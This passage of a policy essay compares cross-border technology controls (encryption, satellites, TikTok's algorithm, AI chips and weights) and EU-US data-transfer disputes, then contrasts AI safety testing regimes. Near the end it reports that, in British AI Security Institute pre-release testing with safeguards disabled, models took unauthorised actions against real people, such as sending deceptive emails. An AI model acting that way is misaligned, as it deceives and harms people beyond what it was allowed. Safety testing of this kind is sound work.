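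Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed the controls, helped pay for the 1999 study. The study counted products without measuring sales, and a US government study had found in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets. The count also can't show how many of the foreign products existed because of the controls. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the count 16 years after the United States lifted most of its limits. It found 865 products, of which 546 (63%) came from other countries, compared with 41% in the 1997 count.

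These surveys are incomplete and used different methods, but if foreign developers had depended on American export controls, their share should have fallen after 2000. Instead it rose. Surviving older companies can't explain the rise, because very few of the 1999 products were still on the list in 2016. Programmers in many countries could write good encryption software from published mathematics, and probably would have done so without the controls.

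Some American development did move abroad. Tech Monitor reported that RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, opened its first development centre outside the United States in Brisbane, Australia. The subsidiary developed and sold full-strength products that RSA could not export from the United States. According to WilmerHale's *RSA Data Security Adopts New Encryption Export Strategy*, RSA's lawyers worked with the Commerce Department to set up the subsidiary, so the government knew about the move and did not stop it.

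The rules treated the same code differently on paper and on a disk. The State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a book containing encryption source code but refused to let him export the code on a diskette. A federal court accepted the distinction because a diskette made the code easier to use. In 1997 European volunteers used this distinction to obtain the source code for PGP, an American program for encrypting email, by scanning about 6,000 pages from legally exported books.

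Other courts were more sympathetic to the programmers. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled, by two votes to one, that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before posting his code. The court then withdrew the decision for a rehearing. Before it could rule again, the government changed the regulations and told Bernstein he could post the code. In April 2000 another appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* covers these cases, none of which ended in a final ruling against the government.

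The controls loosened in stages. From late 1996, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys within two years. The government dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000, it let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers outside embargoed countries after a technical review. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) attributes the change to a long struggle between the computer industry and the government.

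The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, argued in its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) that the encryption controls could still work because a core group of companies, mostly in friendly countries, supplied much of the world's encryption. But it had denied only nine of 1,094 licence applications in the previous year, and it accepted that encryption software sent over the internet was hard to detect.

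### Satellites on the munitions list

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite, Intelsat 708, failed at launch. Two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, allegedly helped Chinese engineers find the causes of this failure and an earlier one, and members of Congress feared that the advice would improve China's missiles. Congress then put all commercial satellites and their parts on the US Munitions List from March 1999, which brought their export under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). A European manufacturer that used even a minor American part needed the US government's permission to send the finished satellite to another country.

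European companies already made satellites, so they could offer customers a way round the rule. In 2002 the French company Alcatel began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites without American parts, which customers could launch on Chinese rockets. The first one flew in April 2005. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) reported that Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, was building one for the Indonesian operator Indosat. It also quoted an executive at Com Dev, a space equipment supplier, as saying the company had bought fewer American parts because of licensing delays.

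The American share of world satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, according to a 2007 government study. The Satellite Industry Association estimated an even steeper fall, from 75% to 45% in less than two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000).

These figures are poor evidence of the control's effect. Hoffner (2020) points out in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* that the association's revenue figures count a satellite in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order. Many of the satellites launched in 1996–98 were therefore ordered under an earlier version of the munitions rules. If the association calculated the 45% in the same way, most of the satellites behind it had been ordered before March 1999. Alcatel's gains are also weak evidence, because The Space Review put its market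 share at about 10% in 1998 and more than 20% in 2004, before any ITAR-free satellite had flown.

Hoffner also blames the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted some of the American industry's biggest customers. In 2001 the State Department attributed the decline to foreign competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. By 2013 the American share had reached 69%, higher than before the control, although satellites were still on the munitions list. Thales had by then given up its ITAR-free line. The State Department had found that the line's most profitable satellite, the Spacebus 4000, contained American parts that suppliers had exported without the required licences.

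Some companies still lost business because of the control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) surveyed 3,780 organisations, and those that exported estimated that they had lost between US$988 million and US$2 billion of sales from 2009 to 2012, or at most US$500 million a year. The Aerospace Industries Association, which wanted looser rules, put the losses from 1999 to 2009 at US$20.8 billion, or about US$2 billion a year (SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*). Both estimates rely on guesses about sales that never happened. The survey is more useful on location, because companies know whether they have moved a factory. Only 19 respondents had moved production or research abroad because of export controls, while 128 thought the controls had helped to create foreign competitors.

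The Defense and State departments asked Congress to change the law. Their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that ordinary communications satellites were no longer critical to national security and that foreign suppliers had made the control ineffective. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries and rejected or returned 0.3% of them. Congress agreed to the change, and most commercial satellites left the munitions list on 10 November 2014, more than 15 years after they were added (Office of Space Commerce, *Export Controls*).

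But Congress kept the ban on sales to China. A European satellite with a single specially designed American connector still needs a US licence to go there, and officials refuse such licences by default.

### China's hold on TikTok's algorithm

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and Microsoft and Oracle were among the bidders. On 28 August China's government added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, which it had last updated in 2008 (White & Case). The change took effect the same day. *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, noted that the list did not name TikTok but that state media had linked two of the new entries to the app. The Commerce Ministry denied that it was targeting any company (Global Times, *China's tech export catalogue revision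 doesn't target any firms*, 2020).

Companies need the Chinese government's permission to export a restricted technology, and both selling and licensing it count as exports (Deloitte's *Catalogue of technologies subject to export restrictions and prohibitions updated* (2020)). Beijing could therefore block any deal that included the algorithm. The 2020 sale never went through, partly because of the Chinese listing and partly because American courts had blocked parts of Trump's campaign against TikTok.

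In 2024 Congress passed a law that banned TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, and that barred the new owners from cooperating with ByteDance on the algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then postponed enforcement several times while the American and Chinese governments negotiated. A Chinese official said in September 2025 that the outline agreement included a licence for the algorithm.

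The TikTok deal closed in January 2026. Investors led by Oracle, the American firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took control of a joint venture for TikTok's American business, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The joint venture is to retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's American cloud. Representative John Moolenaar had worried that a licence would leave TikTok dependent on ByteDance's algorithm, a dependence the 2024 law was supposed to prevent.

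Beijing got much of what it wanted, since the algorithm left China only under licence, more than five years after the listing. The restriction is still in force. The deal also affected where a model is trained, because the American version must now be trained in the United States. But this changed less than it might seem, because TikTok had been sending its American users' traffic to Oracle's servers since 2022. The listing also did not deprive Americans of this kind of technology, since Instagram and YouTube had their own recommendation algorithms and copied TikTok's short-video format within months.

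### Copying, cost and suppliers

A control works best when the product is hard to copy, expensive to make and available from few suppliers. CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* similarly concludes from the satellite case that controls work best when the supply chain is concentrated in a few places, and that they usually delay a determined rival without stopping it.

| Product | Copying it | Making a substitute | Suppliers |
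|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Almost free | A few skilled programmers can do it | Hundreds of companies in dozens of countries |
| Commercial satellites | As hard as building another | Takes years and often costs over US$100 million | A few large manufacturers, mostly American and European |
| TikTok's algorithm | Easy for anyone who obtains the files | Takes a large engineering team and many users | ByteDance, with rivals that have their own |
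| Model weights | Easy for anyone who obtains the file | Takes tens of thousands of chips for a frontier model | A few mostly American and Chinese developers |
| Advanced AI chips | Very hard, even with the design | Takes factories that cost over US$10 billion | Nvidia and a few others, mostly using factories in Taiwan |

### The precedents for weights

Encryption software is the best precedent for open weights. Both are files that anyone can copy and post, and a government can stop its own companies from publishing them without stopping foreign ones. If the US government had banned open-weight models in 2025, American companies would have obeyed, and people would still have been able to download Kimi K3 from Moonshot.

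The encryption precedent applies less well to frontier AI because a substitute costs more to develop. Hoffman and colleagues listed 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products. At most a couple of dozen companies in the world can train a model near the frontier, so their governments could in principle agree on common limits. Both the United States and China would have to take part, and a single developer that kept publishing its models could undo the agreement.

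Weights also become outdated faster than encryption software, which can stay useful for decades if nobody breaks its algorithm. A frontier model usually falls behind within a year, so a control that keeps its weights out of other hands for 12 months could be worth having even if they leak later. Running weights takes a lot of computing power, and they are too large to export in print through the loophole for books. At 5,000 numbers a page, a model with a trillion parameters would fill 200 million pages.

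Closed weights are more like TikTok's algorithm, because one company keeps the files secret and its home government can forbid it to sell or license them. China's restriction was effective because any buyer needed ByteDance's cooperation. The US government has the same power over Anthropic and OpenAI, but a Chinese developer can train its own model or distil theirs without the companies' permission, and a thief could steal the weights without it.

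### The precedent for chips

Satellites are the closest precedent for chips. Both are expensive physical goods made by a few manufacturers, and in both cases the United States controlled foreign companies' sales of products with American content. Customers also found ways to use both without importing them. Countries that couldn't buy a satellite could buy images or communications capacity from another owner, much as Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

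The satellite rules covered sales to allies as well as rivals, which gave allied companies a reason to avoid American parts. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to repeating this, because it limited sales even to some EU members. The November 2026 rule does the same on a smaller scale in Malaysia and four other countries.

Buyers of AI chips would find American technology much harder to avoid than Alcatel did with satellites. Europe had its own satellite industry in 1999, but even chips made in Taiwan fall under US rules, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The main alternative to Nvidia's chips outside American control comes from Huawei, a company in China, which the controls target.

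Chips also change faster than satellites did. The 2012 government review could describe ordinary communications satellites as widely available because foreign manufacturers had caught up with a technology that was no longer changing much. Huawei is trying to catch up with a company whose chips are still improving quickly. Chip controls could therefore hold back a rival for longer than the satellite rules did, as long as only a few companies control the machines that make the chips.

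## Disputes over data sent from Europe to the United States and China

China could delay the sale of TikTok because the algorithm belonged to one Chinese company. The European Union has less control over its residents' personal data because American companies already store a great deal of it, but those companies need legal permission to keep receiving more. The EU's top court has withdrawn that permission twice since 2015, and European regulators have fined companies over transfers to both the United States and China.

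### Safe Harbor and the first Schrems case

In 2000 the European Commission accepted that personal data was safe with American companies that agreed to follow the Safe Harbor privacy principles. Companies certified their own compliance, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, could act against those that broke their promises. The principles did not bind the US government, and companies could set them aside when national security required it.

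In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from large American internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then asked the Irish privacy regulator to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to its American parent. The regulator refused because the European Commission had already approved Safe Harbor, and an Irish court sent the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice.

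The Court ruled for Schrems in October 2015, in the judgment known as Schrems I. It held that regulators must look into such complaints even when the Commission has approved a country, although only the Court can annul the approval. It annulled the Commission's approval of the United States because the Commission had never established that US law met the required standard of protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. The Court held that giving authorities general access to the content of people's messages violates the essence of the right to privacy. Europeans also had no legal means of seeing, correcting or deleting what US agencies held about them.

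### Privacy Shield and the second case

The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2016. It put more detailed duties on companies and added an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance.

Facebook had meanwhile switched to standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms approved by the Commission, and Schrems complained about those too. In July 2020, in Schrems II, the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield. It objected mainly to Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special US court approves the programme once a year, but not each target. The Court of Justice found that Section 702 did not limit surveillance of foreigners to what was strictly necessary,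 and that Europeans had no rights they could enforce against the agencies in court. The ombudsperson did not make up for this, because the office was part of the executive and could not give the agencies binding orders.

The Court let companies keep using the standard clauses, but a contract between two companies cannot bind a government. The sender therefore has to stop the transfer if the law in the other country prevents the recipient from keeping to the contract, and a regulator has to stop it if the sender does not. This made the clauses a much less secure alternative for transfers to the United States, because the surveillance law that had led the Court to strike down Privacy Shield also applied to data sent under the clauses.

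### Executive Order 14086 and the Data Protection Review Court

American officials had to find a remedy for people who could not prove that anyone had spied on them. Ordinary US courts were unsuitable. Christakis, Propp and Swire explain in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that a person can sue in federal court only after showing an actual injury, which few targets of secret surveillance can do. A new court created by Congress would almost certainly have faced a constitutional challenge over the independence of its judges.

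President Biden instead signed Executive Order 14086 in October 2022. It requires surveillance of foreigners to be necessary for a recognised intelligence purpose and proportionate to it. It also set up a two-stage complaints procedure. A European complains to a national regulator, which forwards the complaint to Washington. An officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence then investigates. The complainant or an intelligence agency can ask for a review by the Data Protection Review Court, whose three-judge panels can order the agencies to delete data or stop a search. Complainants get a standard reply that either the review found no violation or the court ordered a remedy, so they never learn whether anyone watched them.

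Despite its name, the review court is part of the Justice Department. Its independence comes from a department regulation. The attorney general must pick judges from outside the government for fixed terms, may not supervise their daily work and can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct. On this basis, the Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. Companies make nearly the same commitments under it as they did under Privacy Shield.

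### The General Court's Latombe judgment

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the approval. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) goes through the court's reasoning on the three main points.

Latombe argued that the review court was not independent, partly because the attorney general must consult the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, before choosing its judges. The General Court answered that the board must have members from both parties, none of whom may hold another government post, and that the rules on appointing and removing judges protected them well enough. Latombe also objected that US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court held that Schrems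 II requires judicial review but not in advance, so it was enough for the review court to examine the collection afterwards.

His third point concerned automated decisions, such as when a computer refuses someone a loan. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions, but the United States has no general rule like it. The General Court replied that the GDPR would often still apply to the company making the decision, and that American laws on credit, housing, jobs and insurance would cover most other cases.

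The judgment may not settle much, because the General Court could consider only the law and facts as they stood in July 2023. The judges relied on the oversight board's bipartisan membership, although President Trump had dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it without enough members to open new investigations.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. Two concern the review court. Latombe argues that its judges are badly protected and that it is not a tribunal established by law. The third concerns bulk collection without prior approval, and the fourth the president's power to add to its permitted purposes in secret. The tribunal ground may be the most dangerous for the framework, since nobody disputes that an executive order and a regulation created the review court. The General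 Court looked at the safeguards and treated the form of the document as unimportant. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* points out that the Court of Justice has been more sceptical of US surveillance than the General Court, and has already annulled two decisions that the Commission defended.

### The Supreme Court ends the FTC's independence

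On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter, a case about the president's dismissal of FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter. Congress had allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court held that this protection was unconstitutional because the FTC exercises executive power and the president must be able to control those who do.

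EU treaty law requires an independent authority to supervise data protection, and the Commission had named the FTC as the American equivalent. On the day of the ruling, noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). The next day Schrems, who chairs noyb, sent the Commission a letter, *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), asking it to plan an orderly repeal with a transition period and announcing that the group would otherwise go to court. He also argued that the ruling had destroyed the independence of the Data Protection Review Court, because if Congress may not create an independent executive body, a president cannot create one by order.

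Christakis and his co-authors reject that last step. They argue that the Supreme Court limited what Congress may impose on a president but did not stop the executive from binding itself. The majority also left open whether Congress may protect officials who decide cases, as the review court's judges do. Their reading of the ruling is more convincing, though the three professors are not neutral, since they had argued in 2022 that an order and a regulation could satisfy EU law. Even on their reading, the executive is bound only while the order and the regulation are in force, and a president can revoke an order at any time. Nash thinks this unlikely unless a president wants to end the EU's approval, and expects that revocation would make transatlantic business more costly and its legal position less clear.

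The claim about the FTC is harder to answer because the European Commission's decision describes FTC commissioners as removable only for cause, which is no longer true. Talus (2026), the chair of the European Data Protection Board, quoted this passage in a letter, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, and asked the Commission to assess whether the framework still works.

Officials on both sides played down the litigation's threat to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework at a conference in November, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Commerce Department, saw no "practical impact", because the FTC can still punish companies that break their commitments and most complaints are resolved before they reach it. His answer covers the FTC's powers but not the objection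 that a president can now tell it how to use them. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the assessment was continuing and that the ruling mainly concerned companies' conduct rather than government surveillance.

Klingvall's distinction affects what companies could do if the framework fell. If the Court of Justice objected only to the FTC, they could switch to standard contractual clauses, which European regulators and the people whose data is involved enforce. If it objected to American surveillance, they could not easily switch, because data sent under those clauses is subject to the same surveillance. Latombe's appeal therefore threatens more transfers than the argument about the FTC, even though the FTC has had most of the attention.

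More than 3,700 organisations were using the framework in November 2026, and Schrems had not yet filed his new case. His first two cases took a little over two years and about four and a half years from complaint to judgment, so a case begun in early 2027 might end between 2029 and 2031. In *Datentransfers in die USA*, a report in the German newspaper taz, Rath (2026) advises European companies to start thinking about alternatives now.

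### Meta's fine and the order it never had to follow

The largest fine in the GDPR's history came out of Schrems's original complaint. After Schrems II, Meta, Facebook's parent company, kept sending European users' data to the United States under standard clauses, with some extra safeguards. In May 2023 the Irish regulator decided that the clauses and safeguards did not overcome the problems the Court of Justice had found in US law. It fined Meta €1.2 billion and gave it five months to suspend further transfers and six months to stop unlawfully storing European data in the United States. The regulator had not wanted to impose a fine, but other European authorities objected and the EDPB overruled it.

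The fine was about 3% of Meta's profit for the year, but the order to stop transfers could have hurt the company much more. Meta had told investors in 2022 that without a legal way to move data it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe. It did not propose to run a separate European network on European servers. Two months after the fine, and three months before transfers had to stop, the Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework. Meta joined it and continued transferring data.

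### TikTok's fine and its European data centres

The Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, €485 million of it for transferring European users' data to China and €45 million for not explaining the transfers properly to users. Staff in China could view the data remotely, which counts as a transfer even though most of the data was stored elsewhere. TikTok had failed to show that the data was protected to European standards when staff viewed it this way. In its own legal assessment, TikTok had identified Chinese laws on counter-espionage, terrorism and national intelligence that differ substantially from EU law.

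TikTok had told the regulator throughout the inquiry that it did not store Europeans' data on servers in China. In April 2025 it admitted discovering that a limited amount had been stored there, and the regulator opened a second inquiry that July. The decision in the first inquiry also ordered TikTok to stop the transfers unless it could make them lawful within six months. TikTok appealed, and in late 2025 the Irish High Court put that order on hold.

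TikTok had already announced Project Clover in March 2023, eighteen months after the Irish inquiry opened. The €12 billion, ten-year programme is meant to keep European users' data in data centres in Ireland and Norway, and later Finland. NCC Group, a British security company, monitors who gets access. The programme's cost averages €1.2 billion a year, more than twice the fine.

TikTok's Project Clover is the clearest case of European data rules leading a company to put computers in Europe. But those computers store user accounts, videos and viewing records, and TikTok has not said that it uses them to train large models. Storing the data in Europe also does not settle the legal dispute over transfers to China as long as staff there can open the files.

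### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. The company stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, and regulators reacted within days.

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where the data went. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

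South Korea's regulator was more cooperative and obtained more changes from DeepSeek. DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean stores in February while the regulator examined it. In April the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The data included what people had typed into the chatbot, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending those messages, let users keep their chats out of training, and returned the app to the stores at the end of April.

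In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for sending it. When DeepSeek did none of these, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The two companies had to review the report but could decide what to do. Collecting data directly from users does not count as a transfer, so the commissioner relied on DeepSeek's passing the data on to processors in China.

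DeepSeek publishes its weights, so none of these actions stopped Europeans from using its models. Microsoft put DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud service in the same week that Italy acted against the app. A hospital in Milan could run the model on a local server without sending data to China. The regulators' objections applied only to DeepSeek's hosted service and gave customers a reason to have someone else run the model.

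### Whether anyone moved model building

No developer has said publicly that it moved the training of a model because of these disputes. Since the 2023 fine, Meta has announced its largest training sites in Ohio and Louisiana. DeepSeek changed its privacy settings for Korea and went on building models as before. A company could have quietly ruled out a site because of the Schrems cases, but the companies under the heaviest pressure, which were the most likely to move, did not do so.

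Moving the chips to Europe would also have done little about the Court's main objection. An American company generally has to hand over data it controls, even if the server is in Dublin. If Meta trained its models in Ireland, its Irish data could stay there but would still be subject to Section 702. The objection would disappear only if a company beyond the reach of American law held the data. This gives Europeans a reason to choose European suppliers, but does not give Meta a reason to build in Europe.

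ByteDance has faced three kinds of border rule at once. American chip controls led it to train large models in Malaysia. The American law on the sale of TikTok led to a version of the algorithm that has to be retrained in the United States. European privacy rules led it to use data centres in Ireland and Norway for storage. Only the two American measures affected where models were trained. They restricted chips and control of the algorithm, whereas the European rules concerned users' records.

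A future judgment could test this more severely. If the Court of Justice annulled the framework because of American surveillance, and regulators then enforced the ruling against standard clauses, as they did with Meta, American developers could no longer send European users' chats to Texas. They could refine a model on those chats in a European data centre or leave them out. Meta's conduct in Europe suggests they would leave them out.

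### What Europe obtained, and what it did not

The United States made larger concessions each time the Court of Justice annulled a data-transfer arrangement. After the first judgment it offered an ombudsperson, and after the second it offered an order limiting surveillance and a body that can overrule the intelligence agencies. The Court was largely responsible for these concessions, since no domestic American dispute explains why the government would set up a special procedure for foreigners' complaints. The Commission had accepted much less in 2000 and 2016.

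| What the Court of Justice required | What the United States provided | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance only where strictly necessary | Tests of necessity and proportionality in Executive Order 14086 | A new order from any president |
| An independent body with binding powers | The Data Protection Review Court | Revoking the order or changing the regulation |
| Limits on Section 702 written into law | Nothing from Congress for foreigners abroad | Not applicable |

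The limits and the complaints procedure protect data that companies send under standard clauses as well as data sent under the framework. Christakis and colleagues note that the procedure would remain in place if the Court annulled the framework because of the FTC.

Congress made one earlier concession, the Judicial Redress Act of February 2016, which lets citizens of approved countries sue in American courts over some records that they or their governments have shared with US authorities. But the act was part of a deal on police data and does not cover intelligence surveillance.

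Section 702 has changed with American politics, and Europe's objections have had no visible influence. When Congress renewed it in April 2024, it widened the range of companies that must cooperate and limited how the FBI may search for Americans' messages, but added no limits for Europeans. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, traces the lapse to a fall in Democratic support after President Trump chose a loyalist to lead the intelligence community temporarily.

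The lapse has not stopped the surveillance either. A court approved a year of collection in March, so agencies can continue until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net. Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want the FBI to need a warrant before it searches for Americans' messages, but agencies could still search for a German's messages without one.

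According to US government statistics, the FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, while the number of foreign targets rose by 42%, from 246,073 to 349,823. Executive Order 14086 was in force for almost all of that period. The order did not make the programme smaller, but agencies may still have followed it, since each new target may have met its tests.

The EU has won no comparable concessions from China. No European court ruling has led Beijing to limit its intelligence laws or offer Europeans a complaints body. Only TikTok and DeepSeek have made changes, to their own systems and at their own expense. Europe also has less leverage over China, because a ban on transfers there would mainly affect a few Chinese apps and European firms with Chinese offices, while a ban on transfers to the United States would disrupt thousands of companies on both sides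 of the Atlantic.

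## Whether controls divide safety rules and safety testing

Europe and the United States have negotiated over surveillance, but the EU, the United States and China have each written their own AI safety rules. Cross-border controls could be one cause, since a government that cannot examine a foreign model has to rely on its own tests and rules. If controls were the main cause, the rules should have diverged after the controls began.

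### What each government asks of developers

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 55, the developer must test such a model, which includes trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the serious risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the model and the machines that store it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

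A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to use independent evaluators in most cases. They have two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, and up to 15 days for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

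The American arrangements are formally voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026, told officials to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order does not cover incident reporting.

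Officials finished the details of this review in August but did not publish them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, companies must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access.

In September, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors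 by 31 December and to settle standards for the controls in January. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 already required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

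China regulates chatbots mainly as sources of content. Before offering one to the public in China, a company has to pass a security assessment and register the model with the authorities. A national standard in force since November 2025 describes the tests. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from subversion to copyright infringement. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

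| | Testing | Incident reporting | Security of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers must test models with systemic risk; the code adds outside evaluators | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Legal duty to protect the model and its physical infrastructure |
| United States (federal) | Voluntary government review of up to 30 days; outside auditors under the accord | Task force says developers must report security incidents | Secure storage during the government's review |
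| China | Developers must test answers before registering a public service | Serious cybersecurity incidents, within four hours for most operators | General network-security duties |

The three governments also treat open weights differently. The EU excuses developers of open models from some paperwork unless the model poses a systemic risk. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is very probably large enough to exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The American framework leaves out open models. A lobbyist told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese ones. China's registration rule covers the chatbot that Moonshot runs in China but not the weights that foreigners download.

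### Domestic politics came first

Most of these differences are older than the controls that might explain them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 18 months before the first rule on AI chips. China has required companies to register recommendation algorithms since March 2022, and its chatbot rules grew out of the same system for controlling online content. American policy changed with the presidency. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

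The US government had also turned against common rules before it restricted access to any model. It refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration in February 2025. A year later, its delegation to the New Delhi summit promoted a "rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The New Delhi declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk contrasts with the emphasis on safety at the first summit in 2023.

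Industry lobbying shaped the length of the American review. A May draft of Executive Order 14409 gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows 30 days.

Safety rules in China and the EU have moved closer together on which dangers matter. China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, which its standards committee revised in September 2025, covers loss of human control and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The EU's code treats the same dangers as systemic risks. The Chinese framework is only guidance, but the committee expanded it during three years of chip controls.

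The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models changed American practice. Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no licensing requirement, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute. But ten days after signing it, the government used export law against Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model widely only after officials agreed in July.

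The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* takes its title from this sequence. The think tank is liberal and critical of Trump, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer similarly concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out of the review. An export control therefore made American testing stricter and, in that respect, more like Europe's compulsory testing, but through an unpublished process that other governments can't copy or check.

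### Foreign testers and American models

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best place to look for lost access, because American developers have let it test models before release since 2023. It had spent time attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. The order then barred all foreigners, which, as written, included the institute's staff. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by July the institute was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had turned off key safeguards against hacking, so it had much deeper access than a customer, but these tests came after Mythos 5's release in June. During the tests the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails.

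A more serious interruption came in September, without any licence requirement. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, which cites reports by Politico and Bloomberg. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. This was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

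The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times. Both interruptions were short, but a missed pre-release test can't be made up later, because its purpose is to find problems before customers get the model.

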